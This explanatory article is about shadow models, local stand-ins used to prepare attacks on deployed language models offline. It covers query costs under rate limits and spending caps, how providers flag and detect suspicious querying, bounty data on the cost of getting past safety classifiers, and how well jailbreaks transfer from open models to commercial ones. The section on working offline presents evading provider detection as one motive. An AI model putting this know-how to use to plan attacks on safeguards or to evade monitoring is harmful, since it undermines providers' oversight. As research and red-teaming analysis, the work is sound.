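# Shadow models: testing attacks on a language model offline, and the cost and detection of querying it directly

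## What is a shadow model, and why would anyone test on one?

A shadow model is a model that someone runs on their own machine as a stand-in for a target model, which they can reach only through its provider's service. Researchers also call it a surrogate, substitute, proxy or mirror model. They developed the idea around 2016, when companies had begun to sell access to machine-learning models over the internet, and have since applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

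Suppose a tester has 25,000 candidate inputs, a paid account with the provider of a deployed language model, and wants to know which inputs make the model misbehave. The tester could send all 25,000 and read the answers, or first try them on a model run locally and send only the few hundred that look promising. That number is realistic. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), a study of automated attacks on large models, needed fewer than 1,400 queries per 100 test cases on the least resistant models and more than 24,000 on the most resistant, although those totals include calls to helper models that wrote the inputs and graded the answers.

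Trying the inputs at home first pays off only if the home model fails on roughly the same inputs as the real one.

### The basic terms

The provider offers the target model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A query is one request and its answer. The provider charges by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and records every query under the account of the registered customer who pays for it. A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. The query budget is the number of queries a test may use on the target model.

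Filters usually run alongside the model and flag queries as suspicious. The provider doesn't always block flagged queries, so a tester can collect flags without noticing. A filter's false-positive rate is the share of legitimate queries, accounts or time periods that it wrongly flags, and the figure means little without knowing which of the three it measures. A coordinated campaign is one in which a single operator spreads queries over many accounts.

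With black-box access, one can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the values it computes on the way to an answer. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) calls a model white-box if the user can download it and black-box if the user can only reach it through a query interface. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) instead classifies access by what an attacker knows. It reserves "white-box" for full knowledge, including the training data, and uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the weights but not the training data. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are white-box under the first definition but mostly gray-box under the second, because developers seldom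 publish all the training data. For offline testing, it matters only whether the model can be downloaded.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes the target, or teacher, as a function T that turns a prompt x into an answer T(x). The learner sends T a limited number of prompts and trains a student model S on the answers, without seeing T's weights, internal values or training data. S(x) does not have to equal T(x) word for word, because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. The paper's looser standard is whether evaluators with limited power, a finite number of queries and a stated range of prompts can tell the student from the teacher. A student can therefore pass on one range of prompts and fail on another.

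An input that works on the shadow model transfers if it also works on the target model. The transfer rate is the share of inputs successful on the shadow model that transfer. If 500 of a tester's 25,000 inputs work on the shadow model and 100 of those 500 also work on the target, the transfer rate is 20%. This rate excludes the 24,500 inputs that failed on the shadow model. Some of them might have worked on the target, but the tester can't know without sending them.

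### Three papers from 2016

The idea comes from three papers that appeared between February and October 2016. They had different aims, which explains some of the current confusion over names.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues tried to make a remote classifier mislabel its inputs (a stop sign as a yield sign, for instance) using only the labels it returned. The known ways of finding such inputs required a model's internal values, so the researchers trained a local substitute on the target's answers, crafted inputs to mislead it, and sent those inputs to the target. A neural network on MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, mislabelled 84.24% of them. Models on Amazon's and Google's platforms mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94%. These figures approximate transfer rates, but they count every input the researchers crafted, including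 any that failed to mislead the substitute.

The substitute's boundaries between classes had to lie roughly where the target's did, but it did not have to be an especially accurate classifier, and the number and size of its layers made little difference. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) stated more generally that a substitute will work if it solves the same classification problem and the attacker knows its parameters. In that study, neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, could stand in for every type of classifier except decision trees.

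Tramèr and colleagues wanted the copy itself. They copied a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested. BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries at the time, so copying the tree cost between about 40 cents and 20 dollars. It was this cheap partly because the models were small and partly because the services returned precise confidence values with each label. When the researchers used only the labels, they needed up to 100 times as many queries for some types of model. They demonstrated the attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts.

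The name "shadow model" seems to come from the third paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which used it for something else. Shokri and colleagues studied whether an outsider can tell if a particular record, such as one patient's hospital stay, was in a model's training data. Models often respond differently to records they were trained on than to new ones. To learn what that difference looks like, the team needed models whose training data they knew, so they trained between 10 and 100 imitations of the target, called shadow models, depending on the dataset. They used the shadow models' answers to train a separate model that judged the target's answers. On shopping records, its median accuracy was 94% against a Google-trained model and 74% against an Amazon-trained one, where guessing would give 50%. The Google figure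 was still 90% when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data.

Researchers train shadow models of this kind in batches, and the models are useful only because the researchers know what data went into each one. Nobody uses them to try out attack inputs. Privacy research still uses the term in this sense, so it helps to check which meaning a paper intends before comparing its numbers with those in other papers.

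All three papers dealt with fairly small models that sort inputs into classes. The approach can now be used on language models too, because a tester can download a capable open-weight model and use it as it is or train it further on the target's answers. For a while, this seemed out of most people's reach. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, said that only a handful of companies could imitate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that it would be easy to trace who was behind such an attack. Both claims depended on the imitator having to train a huge model.

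### What the name covers now

The simplest shadow model today is an unmodified open-weight model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a study of attacks on models that read images, used a locally hosted Qwen3-VL as its shadow model and sent the target no queries while preparing its inputs. The drawback of an unmodified model is that it wasn't built to resemble the target. It comes from a different developer and has different training data and safety training, so any similarity is due to chance or common ancestry.

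A distilled shadow model is tied to the target because it is trained on the target's answers. Someone must query the target to collect those answers before any offline work can begin, and the provider sees that traffic. The answers can then be reused. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of defences against copying, saves one set of the target's answers for each query budget and trains different copies from that set, except where a copying method has to query the target live.

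As a middle way, the tester can train a stand-in on public data of the same kind as the target's and never query the target. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) did this for models that classify network traffic. This approach suits narrow tasks with public benchmark data better than it suits a general chatbot.

*ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE, lists all of these under "proxy" models. Its 2026 edition rates the two trained kinds as "demonstrated" and the off-the-shelf kind as only "feasible". That last rating looks out of date, given what the Qwen3-VL study did.

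Some shadow models imitate a provider's moderation filter instead of its language model. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Against Moderation Guardrails via Cipher Characters* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a local model of this kind. Deployed services often put filters around the language model, and an imitation of the filter can at best predict what the provider would flag, not how the language model would answer. An open-weight model run locally lacks the provider's filters, so those filters may still block an input that succeeds on it.

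"Shadow APIs", as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Real Money, Fake Models*, are unofficial resellers of access to commercial models, and they are different from shadow models. They often charge less than the provider and operate in countries where it does not sell. Their customers still send queries over the internet to somebody else's machine and have only black-box access. The researchers found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (models on offer) at three of the services, and 45.83% failed a check of whether the model was the one advertised. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

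A fingerprint check like this gives evidence of a swap but cannot prove one, and the results cover three of 17 resellers. Still, a tester who buys from a reseller may be unknowingly working on a stand-in, which is worse than using a shadow model knowingly. The word "proxy" is also ambiguous, since MITRE uses it both for local stand-ins and, under "AI service proxies", for the resellers. The resellers' mixed traffic can also hide a coordinated campaign.

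### Four reasons to work offline

The first reason given for using a shadow model is to save money. Tramèr and colleagues list "avoiding query charges" first among the motives for copying a model, and MITRE's *Extract AI Model* entry gives the same motive. Both have in mind a customer who copies a model to stop paying for it. A tester with a finite list of inputs has less to save. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, 121 queries cost about $0.15 on GPT-5 and $0.21 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the local model had no API fee. At those rates, all 25,000 of the tester's queries would cost between $32 and $44, which would hardly justify buying a graphics card. Longer inputs and answers cost more because providers charge by the token.

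The time it takes to query a model depends on how fast it answers and whether the provider limits the rate of queries. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues in 2016, Amazon's service took about a tenth of a second per answer and BigML's took about half a second, so 25,000 queries sent one after another would have taken about 42 minutes at Amazon and three and a half hours at BigML. A home machine may well be slower per answer than a provider's data centre, but it has no rate limit.

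A tester may also use a shadow model to avoid detection. Papernot and colleagues remarked in passing that a large number of queries makes an attacker's behaviour easy to detect. *From Head to Tail* (2025), on attacks against face-recognition services, likewise claims that a cloud provider can easily spot large numbers of similar requests and block them. Both are judgements about what a provider could do, as neither paper measured what providers actually catch. It is more certain that a provider has no logs of what happens on someone else's computer, and MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* entry accordingly describes offline work on a model as hard to detect. Attackers care most about this, but honest testers have some reason to care too, because a filter checks the text of a query and not its purpose, and a suspended account ends the study.

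The remaining reason to test on a shadow model is access to its internal values, which would matter even if querying the target were free and unmonitored. Someone who has the weights can calculate how a small change to an input would shift the output, rather than relying on trial and error as they must with black-box access. MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer* entry describes an attacker who uses full access to the shadow model to find attacks and hopes they also work on the target.

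An attacker may have all four reasons at once. Academic testers also want to save money and often want the internal values, but they have a further reason, which is to control the experiment. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* gave its attacker no access to any target, so that every target received identical inputs and differences in the results could not come from differences in access. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* reuses saved answers for a similar purpose, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently on a second try.

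An auditor has less reason to use a shadow model. If the provider knows about the audit and expects the traffic, the auditor doesn't need to avoid detection. Testing offline can still shorten the list of inputs to try, but the report's findings have to come from the deployed model, including its filters.

Providers can inspect their own models without a shadow model, and NIST says the main purpose of this white-box analysis is to test against the worst-case adversary. A shadow model can help them assess what an outsider could do. A provider that runs its tests first on a public open-weight model and then on its own system learns how much an attacker could prepare without querying that system.

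## What does it cost to query a deployed model at scale?

Providers charge one price for the tokens a customer sends and a higher one for the tokens the model writes back. The cost of a test is therefore

cost = queries × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the token counts are averages per query and the prices are per token, although price lists quote them per million.

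Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in November 2026. A query with 500 input tokens (a few paragraphs) and 200 output tokens (about one paragraph) costs $0.001 for the input and $0.002 for the output, or $0.003 in total. At that price, the tester with 25,000 candidate inputs would pay $75.

A search that keeps changing its inputs in response to the answers can need many more queries. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, put the requirement of an earlier automated attack at up to 256,000. That many queries to Sonnet 5.5 would cost $768, and the bill for other Claude models ranges from less than a restaurant meal to the price of a car:

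| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | One query, 200 tokens out | 256,000 queries, 200 tokens out | 256,000 queries, 2,000 tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00015 | $38 | $269 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.003 | $768 | $5,376 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.006 | $1,536 | $10,752 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.012 | $3,072 | $21,504 |

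The last column is included because many current models reason at length before they answer, and the customer pays for that reasoning as output. On all four models an output token costs five times as much as an input token, so the length of the answer affects the bill more than the length of the question. Going from 200 to 2,000 output tokens multiplies the bill by seven. A tester who only wants to know whether the model refuses can save most of this by cutting the answer off early, but a tester who has to judge whether the answer is accurate or detailed can't.

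Conversations cost more than the same number of separate queries because the client resends the whole history with each turn. In a ten-turn conversation where each turn adds 500 tokens from the tester and 200 from the model, the tester pays for 36,500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. That costs about 9 cents on Sonnet 5.5, against 3 cents for ten separate queries. Tools also add to the input. According to Anthropic, the definitions that let a model operate a computer take up about 4,500 tokens in every request. At Sonnet 5.5's price, they would quadruple the cost of the $0.003 query even if the model took no action.

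### Discounts for batches and repeated text

Anthropic halves both prices for customers who submit requests in batches and wait for the answers. The $768 job then costs $384, and the version with long answers costs $2,688. Batching suits a tester with a finished list of inputs, but it works much less well for an adaptive search, where each round of inputs depends on the answers to the previous one and the tester has to wait for every round.

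The other discount is for text that many queries share. With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later query starts the same way. On Sonnet 5.5, storing a token for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it back costs a twentieth of that price, so caching saves money after one reuse.

Caching saves little in the basic example, because it lowers only the price of input, and the answers account for $512 of the $768. It saves much more for a tester who puts the same long document in front of every query. With a 10,000-token document before each 500-token input, 256,000 queries to Sonnet 5.5 would cost $5,888 at full price and about $1,024 with caching, excluding the small charge for storing the document. Combining the two discounts would lower the cost to about $512 if every query used the stored copy.

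### How rate limits turn into time

Providers charge for queries and also limit how fast a customer can send them. Anthropic's *Rate limits* (December 2026) sets separate caps per minute on requests, input tokens and output tokens, and a job can go no faster than the tightest cap allows. The caps depend on the customer's tier, and the three standard tiers are Start, Build and Scale. They apply to a whole organisation, so opening a second workspace does not raise them.

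The job of 256,000 queries involves 128 million input tokens and 51.2 million output tokens. On the Start tier, Sonnet 5.5 accepts 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute, and either cap alone would let the job finish in 64 minutes. But it returns only 400,000 output tokens a minute, and at that rate the answers take 128 minutes. Output is the bottleneck on the other tiers too:

| Tier | Output tokens per minute | Time with 200-token answers | Time with 2,000-token answers | Monthly spending cap |
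|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400,000 | 2 h 8 min | 21 h 20 min | $500 |
| Build | 1,000,000 | 51 min | 8 h 32 min | $1,000 |
| Scale | 2,000,000 | 26 min | 4 h 16 min | $200,000 |

These are the shortest possible times, because Anthropic describes its limits as maximums and does not guarantee that customers will reach them. A "ramp limit" also restricts how quickly usage may grow from one minute to the next, so a job that starts at full speed will run into errors. New customers may begin in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic presents as a precaution against fraud. Even so, the tester with 25,000 inputs and short answers could finish in about 13 minutes on the Start tier.

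For the larger job, the monthly spending caps in the last column of the table matter more than the per-minute caps. A Start customer running Sonnet 5.5 at full speed spends $6 a minute and reaches the $500 cap after 83 minutes, with about 167,000 of the 256,000 queries done. The customer must then wait until the first day of the next month or obtain a higher limit. With 2,000-token answers, the same job would span eleven calendar months on the Start tier and six on the Build tier, while a Scale customer could finish it in an afternoon.

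Batching lowers the cost of the basic job to $384, which is under the Start cap. That tier's queue holds 200,000 requests at a time, so the tester would have to wait for some to clear before submitting the last 56,000.

Customers move up the tiers based on their usage history and account standing, so losing an established account does more harm to a customer than losing a new one.

The more capable models have tighter limits. Fable 5.2 can return at most 100,000 output tokens a minute on the Start tier, a quarter of Sonnet 5.5's allowance, so the basic job would take at least eight and a half hours to run. It would also cost $3,072, so the spending cap would stretch it into a seventh month.

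OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a similar system, with limits on both requests and tokens, per minute and per day. Whichever limit the customer reaches first applies, and the limits rise automatically as the customer moves up OpenAI's tiers. The actual numbers are second-hand, from *OpenAI API rate limits* on the blog of Respan, a software vendor. It lists limits of 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute on the flagship models for a new organisation on OpenAI's Build tier, rising to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute once the organisation has bought $500 of credit. If these figures are right and input and output both count towards the token limit, the basic job would take about three hours under the lower limits and 17 minutes under the higher ones.

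Rate limits do little to stop a customer in good standing from running a large test, but they slow down a new customer, mostly through the cap on spending.

### Why reported bills differ so much

In January 2024, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated that 256,000 queries to GPT-3.5-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's cheaper models, would cost $18. That is about a fortieth of the Sonnet 5.5 figure, but this comparison alone doesn't show that models have become forty times as expensive to test.

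Most of the gap between $18 and $768 comes from the length of the queries and answers, and only a little from the price of the model. The queries in the 2024 study contained 40 to 50 input tokens, and nearly all requested a single output token. At that length, 256,000 queries would cost about $28 on Sonnet 5.5.

One-token answers were useful to the researchers because OpenAI's service also returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They reported that Anthropic's service and Google's Gemini service did not offer this at the time. When a service returns only text, the tester has to pay for enough of the answer to judge it. Tramèr and colleagues also needed more queries to copy some classifiers when they used only the labels.

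Sitawarin and colleagues also reported that their own method, which used a shadow model to decide what to send, cost an average of $0.88 per success against a later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. That figure is too low to use as a budget because it leaves out the failed runs. A full run of 25,000 queries cost $3.60, and the researchers multiplied the resulting cost per query by about 6,100, the average number of queries in successful runs. The method succeeded on 74% of 50 test cases. If each of the 13 failures used all 25,000 queries, the average cost per success was about $2.14.

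The shadow model cost more to run than the target. Of the $3.60 total, $2.15 went on renting a graphics processor for the shadow model and $1.45 went to OpenAI.

The researchers also priced a rival method that sent the target an average of only 92 queries per run. It cost $5.34, of which two cents went to querying the target. Nearly all the rest paid for a second model that wrote the inputs and for GPT-4, which graded the answers. The rival was the more expensive of the two methods, even though the other sent the target more than 200 times as many queries. The totals in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* are hard to convert to dollars because they too mix calls to several models.

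Jev is at the cheap end, at about four cents per million input tokens. It is a model from the company TypeSafe that chooses between fixed answers and returns a probability for each one instead of writing text. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) reported in *FlipJev* that 2,000 queries about an email cost around $0.10 and took 1.5 to 2.6 minutes, or 46,000 to 80,000 queries an hour. At that price, 256,000 queries would cost about $13.

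Eleven of the 28 searches that Liu and colleagues ran on emails changed a correct answer. Even if every search had used all 2,000 queries it was allowed, each success would have cost about 25 cents. But a success here means that a model answered no when the correct answer was yes. The 2024 study required an answer that two of its authors agreed was harmful and useful to an attacker. Such an answer is much harder to get, and the $0.88 excludes the human labour involved.

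A price per success means little without the number of times that success can be reused. Liu and colleagues also searched for a single short addition that would work on many emails. Such a search could take up to 50,000 queries, or about $2.50 at the same rate. The addition they found changed the answer on 14 of 30 emails not used in the search. An attacker can try it on more emails without searching again.

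A thousand queries cost about 5 cents on Jev, 7 cents on GPT-3.5-Turbo with one-token answers, and $3 on Sonnet 5.5 with short answers or $21 with long ones. The rival method, including its GPT-4 grader, costs $58 per 1,000 queries to the target. The highest price is more than a thousand times the lowest, but each covers something slightly different.

### The price of one finding against a strong defence

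The successes above all cost little because the targets were weakly defended or the standard of success was low. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, is a better guide to the cost of testing a well-protected model. The researchers tested four versions of the classifiers that detect and block dangerous exchanges with Claude. They offered bounties to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, for a single strategy that would get past the classifiers on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

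The researchers counted a strategy as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on at least six of the eight questions. An answer had to earn at least half the score that an unprotected model earned on a checklist for that question. Since the four versions received different amounts of testing, the researchers divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries, in thousands. The last two columns below turn that rate around and price it at $0.021 a query, the cost of 500 tokens in and 2,000 out on Sonnet 5.5:

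| Version of the classifiers | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Queries per vulnerability | Cost of those queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 53,000 | $1,100 |
| Exchange classifier: reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 113,000 | $2,400 |
| Two-stage: a cheap check passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 114,000 | $2,400 |
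| Production: the first check reads the model's internal values | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 198,000 | $4,200 |

The long answer is the fairer assumption here because a vague reply would not have counted. The dollar figures are rough. Blocked queries produce little output, so the real bill could be lower, depending on what the provider charges for them. It could be much higher with a more expensive model. The second and third versions protected Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic lists at $15 and $75 per million tokens. At those prices, each finding would have cost about $18,000 in queries.

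Anthropic gave the red-teamers credits at first and later free access, so they had no reason to limit their queries, and a paying attacker might get by with fewer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the red-teamers spent 1,736 hours testing the production version. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that is about $87,000 of labour for one finding, some twenty times the cost of the queries. The person who made the finding reported spending only 30 hours on it, but an attacker hiring testers would also have to pay those who found nothing. The largest bounties, between $25,000 and $35,000 depending on the campaign, were also well above the cost of the queries.

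The rows allow only a rough comparison. The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming independent findings. Between campaigns, Anthropic also changed the bounties, replaced four of the eight questions and put the classifiers in front of different models.

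The table also omits some successes. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find strategies that worked on every question against the two-stage version. The rate in the table is what a crowd of bounty hunters achieved per query. A small team with better tools could do better, but nobody has published what such a team spends.

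The researchers counted only the queries of users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, to leave out people who were using the free access for other purposes. That rule could exclude a skilled red-teamer whom the classifiers rarely caught. It also means that the 198,000 queries behind the one finding against the production version included at least 9,900 refusals. Anthropic expected those refusals and had invited the people who caused them, but an outsider on an ordinary account would have had thousands of queries flagged before getting a single result, and would probably have lost the account long before running out of money.

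## How closely does a shadow model match its target, and do results carry over?

An outsider who cannot risk thousands of flagged queries has reason to search offline first. How useful that search is depends on how closely the shadow model resembles the target. Two models can resemble each other in capability (they solve the same problems equally well), in refusals (they decline the same requests), or in weaknesses (the same unusual inputs make both misbehave). A tester looking for inputs that will also work on the target needs shared weaknesses, although people who call one model "as good as" another nearly always mean capability.

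### Capability, refusals and weaknesses

Two models can agree on almost every input and still share no weaknesses. If 500 of the tester's 25,000 inputs work on the shadow model and a different 500 work on the target, the models behave alike on 24,000 inputs (96%), but the transfer rate is zero. The inputs that work have little effect on an overall agreement score because there are so few of them.

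Attacks can carry over even from a substitute that is not an especially accurate classifier. Most of the inputs that Papernot and colleagues crafted with such substitutes in 2016 misled the target too.

Developers mostly teach refusals late in training, once the model has most of its capability, so two developers can start from equally capable models and train them to refuse different requests. The two models might even refuse the same share of requests overall, but different ones.

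Two models can be about equally capable on one task and far apart on another. In their audit of resellers, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model that one reseller seemed to be serving in its place. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3%.

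*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes two standards for a copied model, accuracy and the stricter standard of fidelity. A copy has accuracy if it performs as well as the target in some chosen domain, and fidelity if it gives nearly the same output as the target for every valid input. A copy with perfect fidelity would share the target's capability, its refusals and its weakness to any given input, whereas accuracy guarantees only capability in the chosen domain. None of the earlier high-fidelity methods that Carlini and colleagues reviewed works on production language models, so a shadow model of a commercial chatbot is an approximation.

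### What a copy learns from the target's answers

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how much a distilled model picks up. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT, which was then a few months old, starting from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and Meta's LLaMA, at 7 and 13 billion.

The team tried a broad imitation of ChatGPT and a narrow one. For the broad one, they collected close to 90,000 conversations and single answers that ChatGPT users had already shared publicly. This did not require querying ChatGPT, so a distilled shadow model does not always leave a trace in the provider's logs. For the narrow one, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions with short answers, in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark.

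At first the broad imitation looked like a success. About 70 crowd workers compared its answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of them as equal or better. On Natural Questions, however, the imitations scored as follows:

| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
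| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

Broad imitation made both models worse at answering factual questions, but narrow imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, using far fewer examples. Copying a chatbot's performance on one task is therefore much easier than copying the whole chatbot.

The crowd workers had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA model without imitation training did the same 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself also used a list in 83% of cases, only slightly more often than the imitation. In one example, the imitation's explanation of a technical point was well organised and confident but completely wrong.

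The imitations also produced less toxic text than the base models because they had learned to decline in a similar way to ChatGPT. This is encouraging for a tester who wants a shadow model with realistic refusals, but Gudibande and colleagues measured average toxicity over a set of prompts. They did not check whether the copy and ChatGPT declined the same prompts or had the same weaknesses.

The capability gap was measured between the ChatGPT of early 2023 and copies built on the original LLaMA, both now obsolete, so its size is out of date. Gudibande and colleagues expected this. They argued that a copy gets its capability mainly from the base model, and that someone with an equally strong base could easily mimic another model's persona and behaviour. Base models have improved a great deal since. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of the smaller LLaMA, came within two points of a commercial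 model on hard science questions. The finding that a shadow model may sound like the target but have little else in common with it has held up better.

### One layer of a production model

Carlini and colleagues tried to recover actual weights from the outside. The last layer of a language model converts the model's internal values into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers recovered this layer from two OpenAI models and found the width of three more, meaning how many internal values feed into it. OpenAI gave permission beforehand and confirmed that the widths were right. The costs were low, at least for the small models:

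| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers did not carry out the attacks whose costs they only estimated, because they wanted to protect the weights. The dollar figures also don't show how many queries an attack takes. Finding the width of either GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million queries, more than 150 times the 256,000 queries in the large search priced earlier.

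Recovering a model's last layer is only a small step towards building a shadow model. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the last layer holds about 131 million of 7 billion weights, or roughly 2%. The researchers recovered the layer only up to an unknown linear transformation. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last one. The method does reveal the model's width, which often correlates with its total size.

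After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The ada and babbage models are no longer available, so the prices above no longer apply, but the attack shows that a provider can leak exact information about its model through a minor API feature.

### Do attacks carry over?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open models, which anyone can download, to find text jailbreaks that also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. These products therefore shared at least some weaknesses with the open models.

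The method that Sitawarin and colleagues tested usually succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo with the help of a shadow model, but it kept querying the target and adjusting to the answers. Its success rate therefore shows how well the shadow model guided the search, not what share of offline successes would transfer to the target unchanged.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a large search for universal image attacks on models that read both pictures and text. A universal image would jailbreak a model on many different requests. The search found none that transferred broadly to other models.

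They did find partial transfer between models that started from identical weights, when one had been trained on additional data or for longer on the same data. But images did not transfer between a model trained in one stage and a model trained in two, even when both started from the same weights. If such small differences in training can stop an image from working, an image prepared on a different developer's model is unlikely to work on the target. The chances are better when the target is a modified version of a public model, because the tester can use the public original as the shadow model.

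The researchers suspected that an image offers too many degrees of freedom. A search that can adjust every pixel may exploit quirks of the one model it is run on. Their result applies to universal images. An image that has to work for only one request is easier to find, so the study does not rule out transfer for such images.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a more general explanation, which separates attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal values. A simple case shows the difference. Let g(x) be the internal values that a network computes for an input x, and let its output be W·g(x), where W is its last layer. A second network stores the same values in rotated form, R·g(x), and reverses the rotation in its last layer:

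output of the second network = W·R⁻¹·R·g(x) = W·g(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so querying can't tell them apart, and any input that fools one also fools the other. But if an attacker adds the same disturbance d directly to each network's internal values, the first network's output shifts by W·d and the second's by W·R⁻¹·d. These shifts usually differ, so a disturbance that is harmful in one network may be useless to the attacker in the other.

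The study classes image jailbreaks as attacks on internal values. This makes sense because a vision-language model converts a picture into internal values before its language part processes them, and two models can do the conversion differently. Text jailbreaks count as attacks on the input, and they transfer well even between vision-language models. This favours text over images for offline testing. But the guarantee holds only for networks that behave identically, and a shadow model never quite matches its target. The theory helps explain why some attacks fail to transfer, but it does not predict a transfer rate for those that can.

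A small model can also learn something about a target's weaknesses without imitating its answers. In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained one to predict which of two inputs would succeed more often against a target. Its predictions were right in 69% to 79% of cases on three older models.

Attacks on GPT-4, Claude 2, Bard and GPT-3.5-Turbo showed that text jailbreaks developed on an open model can also work on a commercial one. Newer models with different safety training have since replaced all four, so a tester cannot assume the same transfer rates for a model on sale in late 2026.

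### What a deployed system adds

Even a perfect copy of the language model would leave out much of the system that answers a customer's query, most obviously the provider's filters. Testing without them tends to overstate how many attacks will work, perhaps by a lot if the filters are as strong as those in Anthropic's bounty programme.

Deployed models also receive hidden instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the provider or app developer places before the customer's message. These instructions can make a model stricter or more permissive, and the same model may behave differently in a company's own chat app than through its API. Providers also choose settings that outsiders can't always see, such as how long the model may reason before it answers.

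Finally, a provider can consider a customer's earlier queries and restrict or close the account, whereas a shadow model's response to a suspicious input doesn't depend on earlier inputs. An input might fail on the real service because of what the same customer sent the day before, and the tester could wrongly conclude that it doesn't transfer.

### The target can change without notice

A shadow model stays as it was on the day the tester downloaded or trained it, but the target may change. Providers replace models, compress them to save money and adjust their behaviour, often without telling customers. Chen and colleagues compared two releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several months apart, and found that performance had changed significantly, improving on some tasks and worsening on others (cited in Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025, *You've Changed*).

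Drift particularly affects distilled shadow models, because they are trained on the target's past answers. Saving those answers makes experiments repeatable, but if the target has since been updated, a shadow model trained on them imitates the old version.

Dima and colleagues looked for a way to detect such changes without running expensive benchmarks. They had five OpenAI models write 22,000 short texts each (made-up reviews, news stories and tweets) and measured features such as length, emotional tone and the share of long words. They also measured how predictable each text was to GPT-2, a small older model. For each feature, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, to estimate how likely two sets of texts would be to differ at least as much as they did if the same model had written both.

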